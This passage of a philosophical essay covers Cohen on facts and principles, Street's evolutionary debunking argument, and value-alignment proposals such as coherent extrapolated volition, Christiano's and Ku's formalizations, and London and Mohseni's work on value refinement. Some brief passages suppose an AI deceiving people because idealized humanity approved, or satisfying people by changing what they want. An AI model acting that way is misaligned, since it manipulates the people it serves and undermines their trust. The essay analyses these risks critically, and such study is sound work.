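Mandle found this helpful but was not convinced. He replied that a source is reliable only if it responds to the right reasons, and that those reasons provide the justification. He also saw a difference from physics, since it makes no sense to ask what justifies a ball's falling, but we can ask what justifies a principle. Once we have given our reasons for the principle, he did not see what was left to explain.

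His first reply seems to concede the distinction. If an expert is reliable because she responds to the right reasons, those reasons held before she spoke, and her word is evidence of them. His second reply is correct that people use "justify" in both senses in ethics. Another commenter, Pete, said he could defend either moral equality or his rejection of slavery by citing the other. Either defense might persuade someone who already accepts its starting point. But moral equality plausibly explains why slavery is wrong, and the reverse explanation is hard to believe.

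The distinction also helps with Mandle's main worry, which is that Cohen's view makes it impossible to justify an ultimate principle. If we support the principle with another principle, it isn't ultimate. If we support it with a fact, a further principle must explain why the fact counts, so it still isn't ultimate. But suppose the fact is that the principle fits our most reliable judgments. This fact counts because we should be more confident in principles that fit such judgments. That is a principle about what to believe, and it doesn't help make the moral principle right, so the moral principle can still be ultimate.

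### Cohen's footnote on reflective equilibrium

In a footnote that Mandle quotes, Cohen says he need not deny that people develop a moral theory by shifting back and forth between their initial judgments and more abstract principles. But he rejects any description of this process that "adds factual beliefs to the mix".

Cohen can defend the refusal up to a point. We need facts to test a principle against a case, since "help people to pursue their projects" implies nothing about a broken promise until we know what the promise was for. But the case can be imaginary. If a person asks whether a caterer may stay at home when his absence would ruin a wedding, her answer tests the principle even if no such caterer exists. An ultimate principle has to hold whatever the facts are, so Cohen can say that the test requires only suppositions, not beliefs about the actual world.

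This defense doesn't cover facts about the person who is judging. Suppose she decides that a real caterer, who is her brother, did nothing wrong. Their relationship has no bearing on whether he had to keep his promise, but she should consider it when deciding how far to trust her judgment. Rawls likewise sets aside judgments that people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. We need factual beliefs about ourselves to identify such judgments.

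Bertram guesses that Cohen would accept even a reflective equilibrium that relies on facts as a good way to reach true moral beliefs. On this reading, Cohen would deny only that the facts help make ultimate principles true, which is all his thesis requires. A commenter called Rob doubts that Cohen kept the two issues separate, because the footnote seems to apply a claim about explanation to the justification of beliefs. Rob's reading fits the footnote better, but Bertram's makes Cohen's view easier to defend.

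Rob also asks whether Cohen's criticism of Rawls would survive if the original position only justified our beliefs about principles. Much of it would. Someone who treats the original position as a method of discovery still has to explain what each fact does in it. When talented people hold out for 160, the parties use that fact to predict what will happen under each scheme, not as evidence that unequal pay is just. Cohen can still ask why the predicted result matters.

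### Adults who live for twenty-four hours

Some judgments about cases are better evidence than others. Cohen was bewildered by his own case of adults who live for only twenty-four hours. In a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mandle points out that Cohen still expects us to find our principles by examining our judgments about particular cases. These judgments, Mandle adds, typically depend heavily on facts. He thinks we are more likely to learn about justice by keeping to human beings in familiar circumstances. He also cites Pogge, who imagines worlds where there are no clearly separate individuals, or where some lives are much longer than others.

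Mandle's advice about evidence is sensible, and Cohen could take it without changing his thesis. But familiar cases may not be enough to choose between rival theories. Newton's law of gravity fits what people see when they drop balls, but it gets the orbit of Mercury slightly wrong. Einstein's theory gets the orbit right, and nobody could have chosen between the two theories by dropping balls. Rival moral principles may also give the same answer in every ordinary case, just as the rules for sharing food did until there was a surplus. A weak judgment about a remote case may then be the only evidence we have for choosing between them.

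Some questions about remote cases are also easier than others. An hour's wait at a clinic would take up about 4 percent of a twenty-four-hour life, the equivalent of more than three years for someone who lives to 80. Most people would agree that keeping someone with so short a life waiting is serious, because they can work this out from how they value their own time. But they may have no idea whether it is unfair that someone born on a wet day spends her whole life in the rain.

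### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Even our firmest judgments about people like us may be poor evidence if they have the wrong kind of origin. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that evolution creates this problem for realists about value. Realists, in her sense, believe that some truths about what is good, or what we ought to do, hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. A realist could easily regard Cohen's ultimate principles as such truths, though Cohen's thesis doesn't commit him to realism.

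Street's first premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Creatures that sought out danger or attacked their own young would have left few descendants. Across times and cultures, people tend to think that their survival matters, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favors. Street thinks our ancestors inherited simpler tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, rather than the judgments themselves. She thinks these tendencies, which chimpanzees seem to share, strongly influenced the judgments we make now. If we had evolved to be more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, we would probably have different views about infanticide. She admits that the evolutionary details are speculative.

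Realists must then say how this influence relates to the truths they believe in. If there is no relation, most of our judgments about value would probably be mistaken. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine your course, in which case you would get there only by luck.

A realist may answer that people have corrected their judgments by reflecting. Street replies that when we reflect, we can only test some evaluative judgments against others, along with our beliefs about the facts. (Unlike Cohen, she takes it for granted that the facts belong in the test.) If most of the judgments we start with are mistaken, we are testing mistaken judgments against other mistaken judgments.

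Suppose instead that there is a relation, because natural selection favored ancestors who could grasp the truth about value, as it favored fast cheetahs. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. It competes with what she calls the adaptive link account, on which the judgment that you should care for your children helped your ancestors to reproduce because it led them to care for their children, whether or not the judgment was true.

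Street thinks the adaptive link account is better in three ways. It is simpler, since it needs no independent truths about value. It is clearer, because an animal that fails to notice a predator may get eaten, but it is hard to see what harm would come to an animal that failed to notice a truth about value. It also explains more, because it can explain why people tend to favor their own group even if, as many of us now think, outsiders don't deserve worse treatment.

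She concludes that realism is false, not that we know nothing about value. If truths about value depend on our attitudes, there are no independent truths about value that natural selection could have led us away from.

### How realists reply

In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the tracking account by arguing that the three main objections to it fail. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues that realists can accept the first half of the dilemma if a particular normative claim is true, and the second half if it is false. Either way, the dilemma would give them no new reason to doubt what they know.

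Other realists, such as David Enoch, look for a third factor that explains both why we make a judgment and why it is true. Suppose that survival is usually good. Natural selection favored creatures that valued their survival, so they came to value something good without perceiving any truth about value. This removes the coincidence, but only if survival really is good, which is one of the judgments in question. Similarly, a sailor who assumes that the winds blow towards Bermuda can explain how he got there, but his explanation is not evidence that the island in front of him is Bermuda.

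*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes another common reply. If Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, and it is much harder to accept that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. This reply matters for every argument about the origins of our values, because they all rely on claims about what people have reason to believe.

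### How a fact about origins lowers confidence

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You no longer have a good reason to hold the belief, though it could still be true, and in fact one species of baobab is native to northwestern Australia. An evolutionary debunking argument has the same structure, combining a causal claim, that natural selection shaped some of our values, with an epistemic claim, that natural selection doesn't track the truth about value.

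Suppose a person is 30% confident that a principle is right and then notices that she is strongly inclined to accept it. Let a be the chance that she would have this inclination if the principle were right, and b the chance if it were wrong. Her confidence should then be 0.3a/(0.3a + 0.7b).

| What her inclination is like | a | b | Her confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 90% | 20% | 66% |
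| Unrelated to the truth | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Usually wrong | 20% | 90% | 9% |

If she thought her inclination was fairly reliable and then learns that it has nothing to do with the truth, her confidence should fall from 66% to the 30% she started with. It should fall below 30% only if she learns that such inclinations are usually wrong.

The figures describe her uncertainty about the principle, not how often it is true, so she can give a probability to an ultimate principle even though it holds whatever the facts are if it holds at all. You can likewise be uncertain whether 1,009 is prime, although it is prime and could not have been otherwise. A calculator that displays "prime" for every number gives you no evidence that it is.

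Her initial 30% presumably comes from her other judgments, so it matters how many of them the argument calls into question. Dale and Saad distinguish local debunking arguments, which target particular values, from global ones, which target all our values in some domain, such as morality. For example, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not universal benevolence, and François Jaquet argues that it undermines our tendency to favor humans over other animals. Someone who accepts a local argument can still reason from her other values, but if she accepts a global one, she may have no basis for deciding what to value instead. Dale and Saad consider global arguments the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up so many beliefs at once.

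We can also ask Cohen's question about the person who took the pill, which is why the fact that a pill caused her belief counts against it. Presumably, the reason is that people should not rely on an inclination to believe something if they would have been just as likely to have that inclination were the belief false. She could accept this principle even if nobody had ever made such a pill, as Cohen would expect. But the principle is about belief in general, and it applies to beliefs about trees as much as to beliefs about justice. It supports lowering her confidence in a moral judgment, but it does not make any moral principle right or wrong.

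Natural selection may also have shaped our views about what we should believe. If so, an argument that debunked all our normative convictions would also debunk the epistemic principle it relies on. A local argument can avoid this problem by excluding that principle from the convictions it challenges.

### Choosing values for AI systems

Dale and Saad apply these arguments to the alignment problem, which is how to make sure that AI systems act on appropriate values. They argue that a debunking argument can matter even if it isn't sound, because it can still affect how confident we should be in different moral views.

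Suppose a developer plans to combine people's preferences into a set of values for an AI. She might exclude preferences that a debunked prejudice has thoroughly shaped. She might also have to reconsider her own exclusion of digital minds' preferences. Dale and Saad imagine that people are biased against digital minds only because of the kinds of cooperation that were available to our ancestors. That bias would be a poor reason for the exclusion. An argument about the origins of our ideas of fairness could even lead her to doubt that her method of combining preferences is fair.

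She also needs a way to act on her reduced confidence. On a view called My Favorite Theory, she should follow whichever moral theory she finds most credible. If she is considering only two theories, she should keep following the first when her confidence in it falls from 80% to 60%, but switch to the second when it falls from 60% to 40%. On another view, she should weight what each theory implies by her confidence in it, so every fall affects the comparison. But she would then need a common scale for what is at stake according to different theories, and it is unclear how to construct one.

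Dale and Saad think it is safer for an AI to respond too little to debunking arguments than too much. Responding wrongly could make a safe system dangerous, and responding correctly would not fix a dangerous one. They therefore suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only with a high level of agreement.

To test the idea, they propose using three copies of OpenAI's model GPT-4. One would respond as a utilitarian, another as a deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong even if they have good results, and the third as a defender of common-sense morality. The researchers would give them made-up data suggesting that the belief that premature death is bad has evolutionary causes unconnected to any moral truth. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person doesn't exist.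 A single vote against would prevent the killing.

If each copy had a 10% chance of voting to kill, and their mistakes were independent, all three would do so only once in a thousand votes. But copies of the same model may share many mistakes, so the risk could be close to 10%. Dale and Saad suggest making the members more diverse by varying their architecture and training data, which would probably help more than giving them different roles. The parliament also makes more sense for systems that act than for people who are only reflecting, because those people can lower their confidence in a judgment, see what follows, and restore it later if they find they went too far.

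### Using the history of our values

If a constructivist view is true, facts about the origins of moral beliefs may help determine which beliefs are true, as well as provide evidence about them. Dale and Saad consider a view on which the moral truth is whatever moral attitudes people would settle on after fully informed reflection. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but certain evolutionary facts would lead people to reject this after such reflection. Evidence for those facts is then evidence against her belief. The facts also help make the belief false, because they affect the result of the reflection. Cohen could accept this and still ask which principle gives that result its authority.

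Loren, commenting on Bertram's 2003 post, imagined an evolutionary naturalist who thinks all principles rest ultimately on the fact that conscious beings could evolve in this universe. Bertram replied that we would face the same practical problems if a demiurge had made us, so our particular causal history can't be all that important to ethical principle. This is a good reply about what grounds principles, but our causal history could still be very important as evidence about which principles are right. If people learned that a wise and benevolent demiurge had designed their moral sense, they would have a good reason to trust it.

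So even if Cohen is right, people can freely use what they learn about the origins of their values when they reflect on those values. A designer who wants them to have full information doesn't need to withhold evolutionary history for fear that their ultimate principles will rest on it. But they also need a standard for deciding what that history is evidence of. For example, someone who thinks that old and widespread judgments deserve more trust could read Street's account of why people favor their own children and become more confident that people should favor them.

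## What a computed reflection takes as given

A designer who tells people how their values evolved has already decided whose values the reflection starts from and what those people may change about themselves. Philosophers faced both choices long before anyone thought of giving the result of such reflection to a machine.

### Ideal observers and better-informed selves

In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is, roughly, to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts and can imagine them vividly, has no particular interests or attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Because the observer has no particular attachments, it could not be a parent who loves their own children best, though it could approve of such parents.

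Richard Brandt (1979) started from actual people. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. A man terrified of dogs might lose his fear by repeatedly reminding himself how seldom they bite. Brandt kept value judgments out of the treatment, so a desire that survives it counts as rational however odd it is.

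Peter Railton (1986) asked instead what a fully informed version of you would want your actual self to want. In his example, a dehydrated traveler named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Clear fluids would help him and milk would not, so his better-informed self would want him to want clear fluids. Railton's change matters because information can remove a want as well as correct it. A mother who knew that her son had reached school safely would not want to phone the school, but she might well want her uninformed self to phone.

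It is less clear why anyone should defer to an idealized version of themselves. David Enoch argues that the natural reason for idealizing is that better conditions help us see value that is already there, and that someone who thinks our attitudes create value can't give this reason. Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how different its roles can be. In Lonnie's case, extra information corrects a belief about milk without changing his wish to feel better. Vivid information about a stranger's life might instead give a person a wish she never had.

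### Yudkowsky's starting procedure

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes a goal for an AI powerful enough to shape humanity's future. He starts from a person's "volition", meaning what they would want if they knew more, and extends the idea to all of humankind. The AI should work out what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together.

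People's wishes to be different matter a lot here. Suppose a man called Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His mind-state shows that he simply hates Steve, but also that he thinks hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The procedure reduces Fred's hatred because he would want that, rather than holding it constant or only telling him about it.

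Yudkowsky's design takes as given the people now alive, the state of their brains, and a first procedure for extrapolating them. "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," he writes, because asking humanity which procedure it wants already requires a working procedure. The first procedure may then rewrite itself, replace itself with something quite different, or shut down.

For this reason he tries to exclude from the first version any rule that would be hard to remove later. His example is that if people must compromise on everything, they must also compromise on how to stop compromising. Earlier in the essay he had proposed requiring more agreement to steer humanity towards a narrow future than to steer it away from one. By the end he had decided that such rules might not belong in the starting procedure.

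He is firmer about moral principles. He imagines designers who write ten commandments into an AI, and objects that human psychology has hundreds of drives, so the AI would disregard everything the ten leave out. The designers would also be unable to undo a bad choice. But he grants that the programmers' starting point strongly influences the outcome. Different starting definitions of volition might converge, or each might lead to a different final definition that is acceptable by its own standards.

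Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* restates the proposal with more definite inputs. The AI acts on whatever most people would predictably want if they knew everything it knows and thought as fast as it does. This version still depends on a rule for who counts, namely the humans who exist now.

### One brain or every brain

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano 2012) tries to specify a goal precisely. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's term for picking out values by describing a process that would find them. Christiano didn't think he had solved the problem of controlling AI, but as far as he knew, his was the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

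The basic idea in his shorter post, *formalizing value extrapolation*, is to adopt whatever values one person would eventually settle on if their brain were emulated in a hypothetical environment with an unlimited computer. The AI only has to reason about the result and need not run the emulation, just as we can be fairly confident, without running anything, that the person would not choose a world full of torture.

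This set-up takes more as given than it seems to, because the person wakes up alone with an infinitely powerful machine, which is not a neutral place to think. Christiano expects them to begin by making pleasant surroundings and some company, perhaps by copying themselves or simulating worlds like Earth. A commenter worried that these early choices could affect all the later ones. Christiano observes that anyone in such a place would realize they were hypothetical, and that he would then change his views about how much hypothetical people matter. Another commenter added that if people's real values are partly selfish, the simulated people might direct the AI to serve them instead of us. So the reflectors learn a fact about themselves that isn't true of the people they are reflecting for, and their conclusions may depend on it.

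June Ku's proposal requires much more input. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes that the AI has unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, detailed enough to include the workings of every adult human brain. For each brain, the AI looks for the decision algorithm that matches the brain's causal processes, compresses its behavior best and interprets it most charitably. The algorithm includes the person's higher-order criteria for choosing what to value and how to make decisions.

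In the later outline *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku has the AI simulate all the ways each person might continue. The AI gives more weight to continuations that are likely, that satisfy the person's own higher-order criteria, and that keep what Ku calls agential identity. A change in values damages this identity if it comes from anything other than satisfying those criteria, such as noise or mere association. For example, a mother's values are distorted if exhaustion makes her care less about her son, but not if she cares less because, by her own standards, she had been spoiling him. Finally, a social welfare function picks something like a center of gravity among everyone's resulting values.

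Ku leaves people's values open but fixes the welfare function and the ontology (the list of things and outcomes that the values are about). Ku's outline measures how far apart people's rankings of outcomes are, and a commenter pointed out that these distances depend on which outcomes we treat as the same. Splitting one outcome into two that nobody distinguishes could therefore change the compromise, even though nobody's values have changed.

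A questioner in the discussion of Ku's *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* raised the deeper objection that preferences belong to the story we tell to make sense of a human being, and that we can't read them off a microscopic description of the brain. Ku partly concedes this by requiring a charitable reading. Two designers with different ideas of what is charitable might find different values in the same brain, so the starting psychology would depend partly on the designer.

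### Refinement, information and forbidden results

In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) look more closely at one part of such a process, which is deciding when to stop and think about one's values before acting on them. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. The two assume that sharing it means each gives something up, until they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

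Suppose the baker values sharing the orange at 5, but would value a share with the rind at 9 and a share with the seeds at 1. If she thinks the two shares are equally likely, 5 is the right average. Once she distinguishes them, she can ask for the rind, which she values at 9. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, refining one's values in this way has positive expected utility.

London and Mohseni's proof assumes that what an option is worth to a person now must equal what she expects it to be worth to her after her commitments are refined. If a father expects careful thought to show that helping his daughter get ahead matters less than he now thinks, he should already value it less. That seems right if he is working out what he cares about, but it would be absurd for him to value it less now because he expects someone to drug him into caring less. London and Mohseni exclude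 such changes by considering only more precise versions of commitments a person already endorses. Their theorem therefore shows the value of good reflection, but people need some other way to distinguish it from brainwashing.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, hold a person's wants constant and vary only what she learns. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance. One true report raises her estimate to 40 percent, and a second lowers it to 20. If she pays for information according to how useful it looks after she inspects it, a seller who knows both reports earns more by showing her only the first. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting her also acquire information about the information, and keep all of it for her final decision.

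Another of their examples shows why she has to keep it. A person can eat rice, raw legumes or boiled legumes. Boiled legumes are best and raw ones are toxic. She learns that legumes are toxic and that boiling removes the toxins. If she uses the second fact only to judge whether the first is worth having, and no longer has it when she chooses her meal, she will avoid the legumes and eat rice. So a designer who promises people "the relevant facts" must still decide which facts those people will have in mind together when they choose.

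Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, would hold some norms fixed whatever any reflection concluded. They argue that AI should be competent, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and that people's differing values should guide it only where these standards allow. They point out that extrapolation already presupposes accuracy and competence, since people who know more and think faster are supposed to get things right. It does not presuppose honesty or lawfulness, so if idealized humanity approved of some benevolent deception, an AI that followed Yudkowsky's proposal would deceive people, while one that followed Kazeev and Phan's would not.

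Kazeev and Phan justify the standards by their usefulness for almost any set of goals, and compare them to Rawls's primary goods. But they would forbid a lie that helps someone recover from an illness, even if it worked better than the truth. Since the rule holds even when it isn't useful, usefulness can't fully justify it. They need a further principle, perhaps that nobody should manage other people's beliefs for them.

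They also expect the standards to exclude more than the standards clearly do. They cite UNICEF's estimates that about 80 percent of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month, and that roughly 30 percent of adults think physical punishment is necessary. Hitting a child at home is legal in over 130 jurisdictions. In those places, an accurate, honest and lawful AI would tell a parent about the harm but could still respect the parent's decision. To rule that out, the designer would have to add a principle about children. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) likewise require AI systems to be safe and let users and communities decide what a good life is, which raises the same question about whose idea of a good life governs a child's life.

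The designs divide the work as follows.

| Design | Held fixed | Supplied as information | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firth | A judge without attachments, otherwise a normal human being | All non-moral facts | What the judge approves of |
| Brandt | One person's desires as the starting point, and the method of vivid repetition | Relevant facts | Which desires survive |
| Railton | One person's dispositions, and concern for the actual self | All non-moral facts | What that person should want |
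| Yudkowsky | The people now alive and a first procedure | What the AI knows | Their values and, later, the procedure |
| Christiano | One brain and an unlimited computer | Whatever the person computes | Values, company and method |
| Ku | Adult brains, the ontology and the welfare function | Every possible input to each brain | Values, judged by each person's own criteria |
| London and Mohseni | Present valuations, as averages | Finer distinctions among options | What each finer option is worth |
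| Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh | What the chooser wants | Facts, and facts about those facts | What to learn and what to choose |
| Kazeev and Phan | Competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness | Evidence about outcomes | Value tradeoffs within those limits |

### Different idealizations, different values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was long drawn to the view that you should value what an idealized version of you would value, but he came to doubt that there is a single such version. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. You are an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. On this view, whether you should value your own interests above all depends on whether your idealization includes reading the novel. You would call its effect brainwashing before reading it, but afterward you would say that it had opened your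 eyes.

The order of experiences may also matter. If ten books or encounters can each change how the next one affects you, there are 3,628,800 orders in which to have them, and the phrase "full information" doesn't specify which to use. Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light. The present Carlsmith can't understand these patterns and would prefer happy puppies. If his idealized judgment makes things valuable for him, he has to settle whether this vast mind is the right idealization before he can ask whether it has judged correctly.

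He considers three ways of choosing an idealization procedure. The facts might favor a single procedure, but no fact determines how much weight reflection should give to simple theories over strong intuitions. The choice might depend on a person's present views about idealization, but these may conflict, and she may be mistaken about them too. It might depend on her idealized views, but that is circular, because a procedure is needed to work out what those views are.

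The objection fits well with Cohen's argument. The fact that a procedure would give someone more information supports using the procedure only if some principle makes information matter in that way. People have several such principles. They trust a self who has read more and distrust one they could no longer recognize, and more facts don't tell them how to weigh these two attitudes.

Carlsmith allows that the results might converge, or that people could tolerate some disagreement between their idealized selves. For instance, none of his plausible idealized selves would devote his resources to eating bricks. How much this helps depends on what the reflection is for. Someone who only wants better guidance than her present opinions give can act on whatever most of her idealized selves agree about. Someone who thinks the reflection makes things valuable has no answer on the points where her idealized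 selves disagree. Carlsmith concludes that on those points a person has to decide what to value, and can't leave it to a hypothetical self.

### Whose reflection it is

All of these designs except Firth's start from the psychology of particular people. That psychology could ground the result, in which case a principle holds partly because people like these would accept it. Or it could only specify whose reflection to run, without being part of why the principle holds.

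Suppose everyone took a drug that stopped them caring about strangers. If people's psychology grounds what is right, the drug would remove at least part of the case for helping strangers. If their psychology only picks out a reflection, the drugged people would start a different one, and the answer from the earlier reflection would not change.

Christiano's design works in the second way, because it refers to a brain as it is at a particular time. A commenter complained that the result would become obsolete as humans modified themselves. Christiano replied that the emulated person could use the computer to run minds like those of the future. The original person would then consider the modified minds, but those minds would not take over the reflection.

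A computer would produce the same output on either reading, since it starts from the same brains. The difference matters to a designer deciding whether to update the description of those brains later, and to anyone worried that a powerful AI might make people easier to satisfy. If people's latest psychology always grounds the result, an AI can succeed just as well by changing what people want as by giving them what they want.

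For some questions, though, people's psychology is plainly part of what makes an answer right. If you are choosing a color for your kitchen, the fact that you hate yellow counts against yellow. The reflectors can hold that people should be able to live in rooms they like, and treat their own tastes as facts to which this principle applies. The attitudes they use to judge the principle itself play a different role, because their approval of it need not be what makes it right.

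### Supposing a fact false

Cohen's second premise suggests a test for sorting the facts in any of these designs, though he never used it this way. The same reflectors would suppose that a fact they used is false. If their conclusion then lost some of its support, the next step would be to identify which principle made the fact matter.

In the earlier formula P = f(F, A), this means changing one item in F while keeping the procedure f and the starting attitudes A fixed. Someone with a computed reflection could do this by running it once with the true facts and once with one fact changed. Cohen's speaker had to imagine a world in which promises were useless and could only guess what she would think.

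A conclusion may survive the denial of a fact that supported it. If two independent facts are each reason enough for a rule, the reflectors will still endorse the rule when either one is denied. They should therefore report how strong the case is as well as what they conclude, and a careful designer would also try denying facts in pairs.

### May parents favor their own children?

Suppose a group of reflectors concludes that parents may favor their own children, at least in time and attention. Four facts might have contributed to this conclusion: children need carers who are attached to them, carers are scarce, most of the reflectors are parents who love their own children best, and this partiality evolved. The table assigns a role to each fact.

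| Fact | If the reflectors suppose it false | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Children need attached carers | One strong reason for the permission disappears | Supplied information, to which a principle about children's needs applies |
| Carers are scarce | The limits of the permission change | Supplied information about a quantity that people can alter |
| The reflectors are partial parents | A different group is reflecting | Starting attitude, open to revision |
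| Partiality evolved | The case for the permission is the same, though confidence in it may change | Evidence about the reflectors' judgment |

We can test the first fact by imagining that children did just as well with a rotating staff of kind professionals. One reflector says that parents would then have much less reason to put their own children first. When asked why the need for attachment mattered to her, she says that children should have what they need to grow up well. That principle doesn't depend on what their needs are. It also limits the permission she started with, because a child may need someone to read to him every night but doesn't need his father to buy him a place at a better school.

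Another reflector says that parents could still favor their own children, because a daughter has a claim on her father that other children don't have. Although the two agreed about every actual family, they found by denying one fact that they were relying on different principles. They can't learn from the test which principle is right, but they now know what they still have to discuss, and the designer knows that research on attachment might change only one reflector's mind.

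For the second fact, suppose three adults have one child each and a fourth child is an orphan. Every child needs six hours of care a day. If each adult has ten hours to give, each can spend eight on their own child and two on the orphan, who then gets six. If each has eight hours, any time beyond six hours that an adult gives their own child leaves the orphan with less than six. If each has only six, giving their own children all the care they need leaves the orphan with none, while an equal division gives each child four and a half hours.

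The principle about children's needs applies at all three levels, but it leaves much less room for favoritism at eight hours than at ten. The first two facts also affect each other. Six hours from three people who each put another child first may not give the orphan the attachment that children need. So the reflectors might conclude that somebody should adopt the orphan, or that their society should make it easier to become a carer. A designer who told them there would always be exactly six hours per adult would have ruled out the second conclusion before they began.

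The third fact enters the reflection twice. It can count as ordinary information about the parents whom the reflectors are judging. Someone might hold that nobody should have to give up a central attachment without a very good reason. If parents felt no special love for their children, this principle would no longer support the permission, as Cohen would expect. But the reflectors also feel this love, and it is part of how they weigh everything else.

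In that second place, partiality can be where the reflectors start. The designer can tell them about it and let them change it if they decide they should. The designer should not hold it constant, since some reflectors may wish they cared more about other people's children. It also should not appear as a premise, because "We are partial, so partiality is permissible" is a bad argument, and the reflectors would presumably reject the same kind of argument from a group of bigots.

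The designs treat this starting attitude differently. Firth excludes it from the judge altogether. Railton keeps it if it survives full information. In Yudkowsky's proposal, one parent's wish that her son get the last place at a good school conflicts with another parent's wish for her daughter. Neither wish is likely to prevail, although both parents may agree on a rule that lets each of them try. Ku's model includes only adult brains, so children would affect the result through what adults want for them, which is a strange way to settle what adults owe children.

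The fourth fact is easier. Suppose partiality came from upbringing and not from evolution. Children would still need attached carers, and a daughter would still have whatever claim she had on her father. So the evolutionary history doesn't ground the permission, though it may affect how much the reflectors trust their feeling that the permission is obvious.

### When denying the fact removes the reflector

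The test worked on the first, second and fourth facts because the reflectors could suppose them false and remain the people they were. They can't fully do this with their own partiality. If the designer removes it from their minds and runs the reflection again, different people give the answer. Suppose these people say that parents may not favor their own children. Partiality might have biased the first group, or the second group might not know what it is like to be responsible for a child, and the change in the verdict doesn't show which.

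To choose between the two groups, the designer would need an independent check on their judgment, as melting ice is for a thermometer. Someone who believes in independent moral truths can hope for such a check, though it is hard to say what it would be. None is available if a person's own idealized judgment is what makes things valuable. On that view, the designer faces Carlsmith's problem again, with two groups of people instead of two versions of one person.

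The test doesn't work at all for some other facts. If the reflectors couldn't compare reasons, or if nothing mattered to them, they wouldn't reach any conclusion, but it would be a mistake to infer that these capacities ground every principle they accept. Cohen made a similar point about the principle that we should respect people's will, which presupposes that people have a will but isn't based on that fact. A designer has to hold some capacities of this kind fixed at the start, because the reflection can't take place without them.

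A designer could address partiality by degrees. A mother might consider how she would judge if she loved her son as much as she does now but had spent a year working in an orphanage, and then how she would judge if she had never felt more for him than for any other child. She may recognize the first woman as herself with more experience but regard the second as a stranger. The designer could use Ku's idea of agential identity to draw the line between them, based on which changes the mother's own higher-order criteria would approve. But a devoted mother's criteria may be partial too, and may forbid her to become someone who would judge her son's claims with more detachment.
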